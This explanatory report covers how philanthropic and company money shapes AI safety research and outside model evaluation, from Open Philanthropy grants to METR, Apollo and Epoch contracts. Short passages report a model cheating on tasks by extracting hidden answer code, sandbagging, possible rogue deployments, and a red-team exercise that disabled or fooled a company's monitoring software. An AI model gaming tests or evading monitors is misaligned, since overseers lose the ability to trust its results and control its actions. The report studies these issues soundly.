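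He sorted most of the grants by name alone, looked up details for a few, and warned that there would be mistakes. The name is usually enough to classify a project grant such as "LLM Hacking Benchmarks", but it is a poor guide to a general grant for an organisation like Epoch AI, whose work goes well beyond benchmarks.

Tom Barnes also separated research that aims to make AI systems safer directly, such as interpretability, from investments that pay off later, such as training and evaluation. The investments received most of the money. He worried that the field would learn a lot about when dangerous systems were arriving but be unable to prevent them, and that nobody would act on the results.

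An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the $28 million was a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years, because the year had two months left and some approved grants weren't on the website yet. The staff member also argued that evaluation can lead to safer systems, because people who see what a model can do and how fast models are improving may be more willing to accept the cost and effort of safeguards.

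The missing grants probably don't explain the whole fall. For the drop to be 50 percent rather than 80 percent, Open Philanthropy would have to have made another $13.5 million in late or unpublished grants, none of it for evaluation. That is almost half the total Tom Barnes had found.

The 68 percent depends more on what counts as technical safety. Open Philanthropy paid for a lot of training through a separate programme that he left out. Coefficient Giving puts its 2024 total, including fieldbuilding and security, at $168 million. Even if all $25 million from the benchmark call fell in that year, it would be only 15 percent of that total, though other evaluation grants would raise the share.

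### Why evaluation's share was so high

Most of the evaluation grants came from the 2023 call, so the 68 percent mainly reflects one decision. Cotra described the background to that decision in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Before 2023, the funder's technical grants often went to academics working on interpretability or robustness. Staff relied largely on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. Then everyone who had worked on these grants left, some for the charitable foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and nobody was in charge.

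After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Open Philanthropy offered emergency funding to people who had lost promised grants. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in six weeks. Some of that money may have gone to technical safety research, which would make 2022 an unusually high starting point for measuring a decline.

Cotra took over the technical grants in late 2023. Before funding a line of research, she wanted to understand in detail how it would reduce the danger of AI systems taking control, and that can take months. She compromised by renewing existing grants in the old, quicker way and putting the rest of her effort into benchmarks. She was fairly happy with the result, but acknowledged that a critic could say she might have funded twice as much research, across ten areas, with less effort.

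Peter Favaloro, who also made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that staff time had limited its giving too much over the previous year or two. It had struggled to hire people with enough technical knowledge. But when it looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start.

Both accounts come from people responsible for the grants, but they are easier to believe because neither is especially flattering to the funder. If they are right, the fall in other grants didn't reflect a judgement that interpretability or robustness had become less important, but researchers in those areas still had less money available to them.

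### The 2025 call for technical safety research

Favaloro built a new team, and in early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for many of the subjects that had lost out. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, and substantially more if the applications were good enough. Grants would range from $50,000 to $5 million and could pay for anything from model usage to a new research organisation.

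The call listed 21 research areas in five groups. Staff marked eight as favourites and said they would hold proposals in three others to a high standard.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | High bar | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending models | 5 | 4 | 0 | Finding inputs that make an agent do what its developer tried to prevent |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 | Studying when a model pretends to accept its training |
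| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 | Spotting harmful actions from a model's internal activity |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 | Estimating the probability of very rare failures |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 | Finding new ways to align superhuman systems |

Capability evaluation wasn't on the list because it had its own call at the time. Three of the listed areas have "evaluation", "evaluating" or "benchmarks" in their names, but about nine mainly involve measuring how models behave. A count by name, like Tom Barnes's, would therefore show much less evaluation here than a count based on what the researchers do.

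Open Philanthropy said that the list favoured subjects its grant evaluators already knew, and that it wasn't meant to identify the most important research. It advised applicants with a choice of areas to avoid the three with a high bar for funding: designing more transparent kinds of model, thinking through the risks from powerful AI, and developing entirely new approaches to aligning superhuman systems. A researcher with one theoretical idea and one experimental idea therefore had a good reason to submit the experimental one.

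There doesn't appear to be a published total for the call or a full list of grantees. Huan Sun of Ohio State University won two grants through it, according to a university announcement that Granted AI reposted. University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) describes another award, of $412,500 over two years, to make AI agents safer and more reliable. The subject would have suited the call, but the grant may not have come through it.

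Evaluation's share of Coefficient Giving's technical grants has probably fallen since 2024, although the amount going to evaluation has probably grown. In 2026 the funder highlighted four large commitments to AI safety, for Resolution, Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the institute for mathematicians. Counting only Epoch's grant as evaluation gives a share of 22 percent. Including all of Redwood's, which is generous, raises it to 45 percent, still well below the earlier figure of 68 percent. The funder chose which grants to publicise, so these four may not be typical.

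Funding for evaluation has probably grown since 2024. Epoch's yearly funding alone now exceeds the $19 million Tom Barnes found for all evaluation that year, although only part of Epoch's money pays for evaluation. Someone would have to repeat his count for 2025 and 2026 to be sure, preferably by reading what each grant was for.

### What AI companies choose to study

AI companies influence research mainly by employing researchers, and their published papers roughly show what those researchers work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts them into nine approaches and considers how much incentive the companies have to pursue each. It identifies three neglected areas: "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in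 order to study them), safety when many AI systems interact, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call covered at least one of these gaps. Its preferred areas included a typical use of model organisms, in which researchers plant hidden faults in models to see whether standard safety training removes them. So the funder was paying for research that companies had less reason to do.

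In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared company and university research on a larger scale. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. For papers written by several institutions, they gave each institution credit in proportion to how many of the authors worked there.

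On that basis, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while almost all research on ethics and bias now came from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that arise once people use AI products. The table shows their counts converted to a rate per 1,000 generative AI papers.

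| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 8 | 16 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 4 | 5 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as persuasion | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Overall, about 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers covered these subjects. If the companies had matched the universities' rate, they would have published about 93 such papers instead of 67. Universities don't sell AI products, yet they neglected most of the same subjects, so commercial motives are unlikely to be the main cause. A shortage of data may matter more, since only the companies can see in detail how people use their products.

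Commercial motives could explain some of the differences. Companies devoted twice as large a share of their publications as universities did to accuracy, which affects how useful their products are, but only a third as large a share to misinformation. Universities may have led in medicine simply because several of them have medical schools.

The search probably missed many relevant papers. For medicine, its terms were words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a study of diagnosis that used none of them. Published papers also don't show what companies study privately. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that Google DeepMind may be publishing less of its research for competitive reasons.

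Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic events. They didn't test either explanation, which would have required knowing who paid for the university papers as well as where the authors worked.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry paid for 0.6 percent of papers at leading AI conferences in 1998, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies supported far more. These figures probably understate the companies' role, because company researchers have little reason to list their employer as a funder.

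The companies have also had far larger research budgets. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in 2021 Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. By 2024 industry was producing 90 percent of notable AI models. University researchers who wanted to study the most advanced systems mostly had to study a company's product.

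Companies can also influence which questions are studied without funding outside researchers. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22. Some of that gap reflects the popularity of the models the papers describe, but researchers who build on widely cited work will often study similar questions.

### How the field as a whole has changed

*Whose Safety?* (2026) tracks the subjects of safety papers. Interpretability and other attempts to understand models fell from 55.9 percent of papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025. Work on robustness, defences, threats and limiting what models can do rose from 18 to 60 percent. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 percent.

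Work on a topic can grow even as its share of papers falls. The 2020 percentages fit a sample of only 34 papers, 19 of them about understanding models. If a single paper on agent foundations made up 0.6 percent of the 2025 sample, that sample had at least 154 papers, including at least 50 about understanding models. On those numbers, research on understanding models more than doubled while its share fell. Agent foundations may have declined, perhaps from six papers to one, but six is very few to judge by.

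Open Philanthropy's benchmark call does not explain these changes well. Research on attacking and defending models grew fastest, yet the 2023 call excluded tests of whether users can trick a model into harmful answers. Interpretability lost ground even though Open Philanthropy had supported it for years. *Whose Safety?* attributes the shift to the spread of large language models and chat products, which researchers could attack and companies had reason to protect. Open Philanthropy's earlier robustness grants may still have contributed, since some of the research they funded would have appeared during the same period.

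There are also far more safety benchmarks than one funder could account for. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 released between 2018 and 2026. Even if each of the 21 known grants from the 2023 call had produced one of these benchmarks, they would make up only about a tenth of the catalogue. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) surveys 210 benchmarks, using search terms that include ethics, fairness and bias. Open Philanthropy had refused to fund tests of those subjects through its call, but researchers elsewhere built them.

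*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed research, found work on a wide range of risks and challenges the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. But it excluded preprints, technical reports and online forums, where many of the groups that Open Philanthropy supports publish first. The review is good evidence that academic research is broad, though it could easily miss a narrowing in the questions that grantees study.

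### How money can steer researchers

Funders influence research most visibly through the wording of their calls for proposals, but their staff also approach researchers directly. MATS, an AI safety training programme, describes placements with the funder's technical team in *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Participants can assess possible projects, pitch neglected ones to potential grantees and write sections of future calls. They read the literature and consult outside experts, so the resulting priorities partly reflect what researchers already believe.

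Grant size also affects which questions are studied. Coefficient Giving has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million this year, and grants that large go to organisations rather than individual researchers with unusual ideas. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a much smaller funder, argued in late 2024 that the minimum grant sizes at most major funders left early-career researchers with few options.

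Open Philanthropy has funded some smaller projects by giving FAR.AI $12 million to distribute. But according to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, the programme had so little capacity to assess applications that it only considered researchers nominated by experts with strong track records. Researchers whose ideas those experts dislike will find it hard to get nominated.

Funders may also prefer work that is easy to check, such as a benchmark, to a theory about superhuman AI that might take a decade to prove useful or useless. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* says Open Philanthropy puts too much emphasis on evaluation, interpretability and visible credentials. The review recommends that Open Philanthropy hire people who can judge conceptual research on its merits, and publish a list of grants that its staff would like to make but its main donor doesn't want to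 fund. Such a list would be useful evidence, because outsiders currently see only the projects that received money. The reviewer has helped some projects raise money from the funders under review, so this isn't a disinterested opinion.

Career incentives can reinforce the influence of funding. Someone who hopes to work at an AI company has a reason to study what that company values, and perhaps to avoid criticising it. Some of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) were worried about commercial influence on research, though their worry doesn't show that anyone changed what they studied.

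Companies that sell evaluations also have an interest in which safety questions are studied. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a proposed research agenda, discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which tests models for AI companies and governments. Several of its recommendations, including better standards for security testing, could increase demand for Irregular's services. These may still be good recommendations, since people who test models are well placed to see what testing lacks.

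### What would researchers have studied without the money?

The most direct evidence that Open Philanthropy changed which research got money comes from an early call for AI safety proposals, in which it helped choose the applicants who reached the second round. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, backed 11 proposals on Open Philanthropy's behalf, and 10 advanced. Open Philanthropy later concluded that those 10 probably wouldn't have advanced without his support. Four of them received grants, so his support was probably necessary for those grants, but the researchers might have found other money for the same work.

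The effect of the 2023 benchmark call is harder to isolate, because so much else was pushing researchers toward evaluation. GPT-4 had made agents look much more plausible. The British government launched what is now the AI Security Institute in the same month the call opened, which created demand for tests of dangerous capabilities. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) describes a shift toward language models and benchmarks across AI research, most of which has nothing to do with Open Philanthropy.

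Researchers also influence funders. The *Expert Survey* (2025) on AI reliability and security asked specialists which technical problems, if solved, would most reduce the risk of severe harm. Its purpose was to guide philanthropic and government funding. If a funder follows such advice, its grants will match researchers' priorities, and an outsider could easily mistake the researchers' influence for the funder's.

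Cotra's remark about funding twice as much across ten areas allows a rough estimate of what her choice changed. Twice the volume would have been about $50 million, or $5 million per area if divided evenly. If evaluation had been one of the ten, it would have received $5 million instead of $25 million, and the other nine would have shared an extra $45 million.

Both differences are probably too large. Favaloro's search turned up few excellent projects that were ready to start. If staff could have found good uses for only a third of the $45 million, the other areas missed out on $15 million. Evaluation's gain of $20 million also includes research that would have happened without the call, probably some of the work on Cybench among it. If that was true of half the research, the call added about $10 million of new work.

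Going by these figures, which are guesses, other areas may have lost more than evaluation gained. The call took up much of a very small staff's time, which they could otherwise have spent making simpler grants. If other areas did lose more, hiring more grantmakers would have broadened the field more than moving money out of evaluation. Coefficient Giving has since hired many more grantmakers.

The argument that Open Philanthropy started work nobody else would have paid for is only partly convincing. Governments and companies both wanted tests of hacking and biology skills and would probably have paid for some anyway, though perhaps not for public ones like Cybench and LAB-Bench. Open Philanthropy can also take some credit for work on model organisms, which companies had less incentive to do.

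The case that a dominant funder narrows the field is strongest for theoretical research. It is hard to persuade a company or a government to fund theory with no immediate use, and in 2025 the largest philanthropic funder advised applicants to avoid several kinds of conceptual work if they had an alternative. Theorists it turned down had few other sources of funding. That may be changing, since the recent grants to Resolution and the institute for mathematicians could both pay for theoretical work.

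## How do AI companies support outside evaluation?

AI companies support outside evaluators with paid contracts, free use of their models, access to unreleased systems, a joint fund and calls for proposals. The OpenAI Foundation has also begun making grants, and company employees have pledged to give away billions of dollars. How much any of this support compromises an evaluator depends largely on who chooses the question and who can block publication.

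### Paid contracts

Epoch AI lists 17 collaborations and consulting jobs, eight of which are for companies that develop leading AI models. The list may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000.

| Company | Epoch's work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Building FrontierMath (2024/25), auditing its data (2026), and a verifier for a set of open mathematical problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024/25), model evaluations (2025), and testing an "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
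| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |

A company that pays for a new benchmark helps decide what people will measure for years. It has less influence when it pays Epoch to run its model on an existing benchmark, because Epoch has already fixed the questions and scoring, but the company may still decide which model Epoch tests and when.

Before accepting work, Epoch asks whether the results will be public and whether it will have full editorial independence over "publishable outputs". It makes exceptions on publication, such as when advising governments on sensitive topics. The word "publishable" matters because control over a report's wording is of little use if the contract keeps the report private.

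Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It prefers to charge the companies it evaluates. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for fair market pay because it wants evaluation to become an established industry. It has four rules on conflicts of interest:

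- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
- It refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It keeps staff with a financial interest in an organisation out of that organisation's evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its results.

These rules don't cover whether a client can block a report, and they can't remove an evaluator's ordinary incentive to keep clients happy. Apollo Research says it ran evaluations for all major AI labs in 2025. There are few such labs, so losing one as a client would hurt Apollo's business.

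In January 2026 Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It raised money from investors and started a separate team to sell software that monitors AI coding agents, giving priority to companies at the forefront of building or using agents. Apollo could therefore sell software to a developer whose models it also tests. Its rule against outside grants and investments doesn't mention product sales.

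As a safeguard, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had strongly supported Open Philanthropy's benchmark call in Cotra's survey, was the first to hold the seat.

### What OpenAI lets evaluators publish

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers it had worked with. The company offers to pay all its third-party assessors, either directly or with free usage, though some decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that payment never depends on the results.

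Outside evaluators have more control over what they test in some cases than in others. In what OpenAI calls independent evaluations, they apply their own methods to a subject such as hacking or scheming. OpenAI also asks specialists to try realistic tasks. For GPT-5, it gave a panel a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. The panel wrote its own biological scenarios and scored how much the model's answers would help a novice.

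In a methodology review, OpenAI does the testing and outsiders check it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside reviewers. OpenAI changed its tests in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review was probably more useful than asking outsiders to repeat the experiment, which few could have afforded, but OpenAI chose the question and the basic approach.

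Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it has released give it broader control. One allows noncommercial research publications only with OpenAI's written approval and doesn't limit its reasons for refusing. Other parts of the contracts may limit them.

The definition of confidential information covers the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date. Suppose an evaluator finds that an early version without safeguards gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and OpenAI later releases a version that refuses. The evaluator still needs permission to publish the finding, because OpenAI never released the early version. The tests that reveal the most about a model's underlying abilities are therefore the easiest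 for OpenAI to keep private.

Another excerpt is less restrictive. It exempts noncommercial research on generally available versions and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. But at least one agreement makes its own terms confidential, so an evaluator may not be free to disclose them to readers.

In May 2026, OpenAI also advised evaluators on how to write their reports. It said that a useful report states which claim the test was meant to examine and gives evidence that the result is valid. This advice is sensible, although many of those reports evaluate OpenAI's own models.

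### Why access can matter more than cash

METR accepts no company money for any of its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. In an earlier fundraising post, METR said that several companies gave it continuous free access, even when it wasn't evaluating a particular model. It cited this as an example of its conflicting incentives. If a company withdrew its tokens, METR's general research would suffer as well as its assessments of that company.

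With enough money, METR could buy the tokens for public models. Other kinds of access aren't for sale, and each helps with a problem that a larger budget wouldn't solve:

- Early access allows an evaluator to give a warning before the public can use a model.
- A version without safeguards helps distinguish a model that can't do something from one that refuses to.
- The model's written reasoning can show that it is deliberately doing badly on a test.
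- Internal records can show how a model has behaved in real work at the company.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. They also shared private information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said that the depth of access let it reach this conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

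A METR researcher also spent several weeks embedded at Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes. METR published the findings, which were unflattering to Anthropic. Access on a company's terms can therefore produce criticism, but a company that expects a worse result can refuse to take part.

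Companies also choose which outside evaluators get access to their models. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models before release, which widened the pool of candidates, but OpenAI still chose among them.

### What evaluators give up for access

An evaluator that runs a private test on a company's servers may reveal its questions to the company, which could then train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is difficult to fully trust evaluators' independence or results unless they have adequate privacy. OpenAI says that, where needed, it agrees not to retain evaluators' data.

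Access also restricts what evaluators can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Each unreleased model gets a codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model counts as a slip, because people could work out by elimination which models it can access.

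METR tells its staff to base any comments about AI companies on public information. They may say that a published safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. But outside official statements, they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that every company's models are far from being able to do a given task. The people who know most about unreleased models therefore can't speak freely about them, and outsiders can't tell whether a METR researcher's silence means there is nothing to report.

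### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an evaluator can depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's unedited reasoning, a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR then tried to measure the model's time horizon at a 50 percent success rate.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported that the result depended almost entirely on how it counted these cheating attempts.

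| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. It still concluded that the model's software and research abilities weren't significantly beyond those of other leading systems, and that the model couldn't fully automate AI research. METR based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So when METR's own test was inconclusive, it relied partly on evidence from the company it was evaluating.

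OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR's informal understanding was that they would check for confidential material and wouldn't try to change its conclusions about risk. METR said the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone, and no other changes it considered problematic. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still supported the arrangement as a way to develop outside evaluation without the extra friction of a formal oversight relationship.

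A company also has some reason to be open with METR. METR took the incidents OpenAI shared as a sign that OpenAI's monitoring worked and would probably catch more serious misbehaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because the models might have learned to hide them. A developer that shares only good news may therefore look less safe to METR, at least if METR suspects that there is bad news too.

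### The AI Safety Fund

A joint fund can put some distance between a company and the researchers it supports. In late 2023, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) set up the AI Safety Fund with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn. The companies and their philanthropic partners together provided over $10 million, less than half of what Open Philanthropy spent on its 2023 benchmark call.

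Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* covers the fund's second round, which awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, an average of at least $450,000 each. The fund had called for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, and received over 100. The Forum said the review was rigorous but didn't name the reviewers.

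About seven of the projects mainly involve testing. For example, SecureBio is evaluating whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and Morgan State University is comparing how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. Other grants pay for defences, such as a system to detect biological threats. The industry's fund also gave money to FutureHouse, FAR.AI and the University of Illinois, which Open Philanthropy was already funding.

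Apollo Research won a grant to build tools that detect scheming. The money came from a fund backed by several companies that Apollo evaluates. Apollo has a published rule against accepting miscellaneous grants from companies it evaluates, though the award may predate that rule. Whether a pooled grant should count as a company grant depends on how much control the companies have over the pool.

The companies' control over the fund may have grown. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, originally managed it. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, took over directly. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security, but it hasn't said how much is left.

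### Calls for proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to pay outside organisations to develop new tests. Its announcement, *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, gave high priority to evaluations for the company's AI Safety Levels, which set the precautions its policy requires for models with particular capabilities. The company wanted tests for risks including hacking, chemical and biological weapons, autonomy, manipulation and misalignment.

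Anthropic's call was broader in some ways than Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call. Anthropic would consider tests of how well safety filters recognise harmful answers, and tests of bias, discrimination and emotional dependence on AI. It was also interested in controlled trials with thousands of participants to measure how much a model helps people. A company has to manage all these problems in its products, so its commercial interests can lead it to fund work that a philanthropist focused on catastrophic risks leaves out.

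Anthropic generally preferred tests with 1,000 or 10,000 tasks to tests with 100, while Open Philanthropy had accepted as few as ten or twenty. A large automatic test suits a developer that needs to check successive versions of a model. Anthropic also wanted safety tests on which a high score would convince experts that a model could cause a major incident. It admitted that experts had usually decided that high scores on earlier tests weren't enough to worry them.

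Successful applicants could work with Anthropic's specialists, who would help shape the evaluations. Their help could make a test much better, because they know where the company's models are weak. It also lets the company influence a test that its models may later have to pass.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a list of grantees or a total for the initiative. Epoch's small benchmark pilot for Anthropic took place in the same year but may have been a separate arrangement. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* noted at the launch that it was unclear how Anthropic would share its findings with the rest of the industry. Without a public record, it is hard to know whether the money produced tests that others can use or mainly improved Anthropic's private ones.

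OpenAI supports model evaluation mainly through contracts, credits and access. Its known grant programmes have mostly had other aims. OpenAI (2025) said its Cybersecurity Grant Program had funded outside security researchers to strengthen defences. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity and society's ability to cope with AI.

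### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become a much larger funder of evaluation than any of these programmes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's work on AI resilience, or helping society cope with the risks of AI.

Zaremba says in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the $130 million in grants the Foundation has announced comes from this programme, which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He said that independent institutions need to evaluate model safety, so evaluators could clearly qualify for grants. If the Foundation divided the money equally among the four areas, model safety would receive about $33 million, which evaluation would have to share with alignment research.

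It isn't yet clear whether any evaluator has received money from the OpenAI Foundation. According to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, the Foundation made its earliest grants in December 2025, giving $40.5 million to 208 American community organisations, and later added $9.5 million for groups that use AI. It eventually plans to give $25 billion for resilience and medical research. Even one percent of that would be $250 million, more than three times what METR has raised.

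An evaluator that accepted a large grant from the Foundation wouldn't be taking OpenAI's money directly, but a finding that seriously damaged OpenAI would reduce the value of the Foundation's large stake in the company.

### Donations from company employees

Anthropic's stock market listing in late 2026 could bring in far more money. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company reached a $1.5 trillion valuation and that its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price.

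TechCrunch estimates that other employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic will add three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Its match could be worth about $53 billion, which would bring the total to $76 billion.

TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety groups are among the likely recipients. If evaluators received one percent of the $76 billion, that $760 million could fund METR, Epoch, FAR.AI and the British institute at their current rates for about four years. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, the share price could fall, and some donors will put the money into funds that don't have to spend it right away.

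Employees choose which causes to fund, so Anthropic has much less direct control over this money than over a contract. The employees may still share the company's outlook, and those who keep some of their shares have a financial interest in its reputation. METR once considered donations from individual employees, within limits, but now refuses them.

Anthropic has also set aside 5 percent of its shares, worth around $80 billion, for the Public Benefit Fund. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* describes the fund as wholly owned by the company and barred from spending on political donations or lobbying. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. If it later paid for evaluation, the money would come from an entity Anthropic owns rather than from an employee's personal gift.

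OpenAI staff can donate shares too, but the company decides when. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that OpenAI opened a short donation window in November 2025, about a year and a half late. Earlier rounds took place in 2021 and 2022. An evaluator that relied on these gifts would have trouble planning its budget, even if OpenAI had no say in which charities its employees chose.

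### How much leverage each kind of support gives a company

The table ranks types of support by how much leverage they give a company over an evaluator, from most to least. The ranking is a judgement based on the known terms, and a particular contract or grant could be stricter or looser than usual.

| Support | Who chooses the question | Who can publish | The company's leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
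| Access to unreleased models and internal information | Usually the evaluator, within the limits of the access | The evaluator, often only with the company's approval | Very high, because nobody else can provide it |
| Paid contracts | The company, or both sides together | Depends on the contract; OpenAI requires approval | High, especially if the evaluator needs repeat business |
| Company calls for proposals | Applicants, within the company's priorities | Terms not public | High over the subject and design, unclear over publication |
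| Free use of public models | The evaluator | Usually the evaluator | Moderate, since another funder could pay for the usage |
| AI Safety Fund | Applicants, within subjects the fund sets | Terms not public | Moderate, but shared among several companies |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | Not yet clear for evaluation | Not yet clear for evaluation | Indirect, through its stake in OpenAI and its leadership |
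| Donations from employees | The evaluator, unless the donor restricts the gift | The evaluator | Low, though the company can affect timing and matching |

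## Does the payer affect the results?

A company that pays for an AI evaluation can gain an advantage from it, but it is much harder to show that its money changed a reported result. The best-known dispute is over FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. OpenAI had secretly paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the answers when it announced a record score. Critics had good reason to complain, but they didn't show that OpenAI had trained its model on the test. The strongest evidence that sponsors affect results comes from medicine, where researchers have compared thousands of trials.

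### How OpenAI came to own FrontierMath

Epoch wanted a mathematics test made of new, unpublished problems that leading models couldn't yet solve. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The main terms were:

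- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI gets the problems and solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch keeps to itself.
- Epoch can test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission before it could publicly disclose the company's involvement.

An outside estimate based on the pay in Epoch's job adverts put the cost of the benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million. If that is roughly right, OpenAI paid far less than Open Philanthropy had already given Epoch in mostly unrestricted grants, but OpenAI got ownership, privileged access and secrecy. So a funder can have more control over a particular test than its share of the evaluator's budget suggests.

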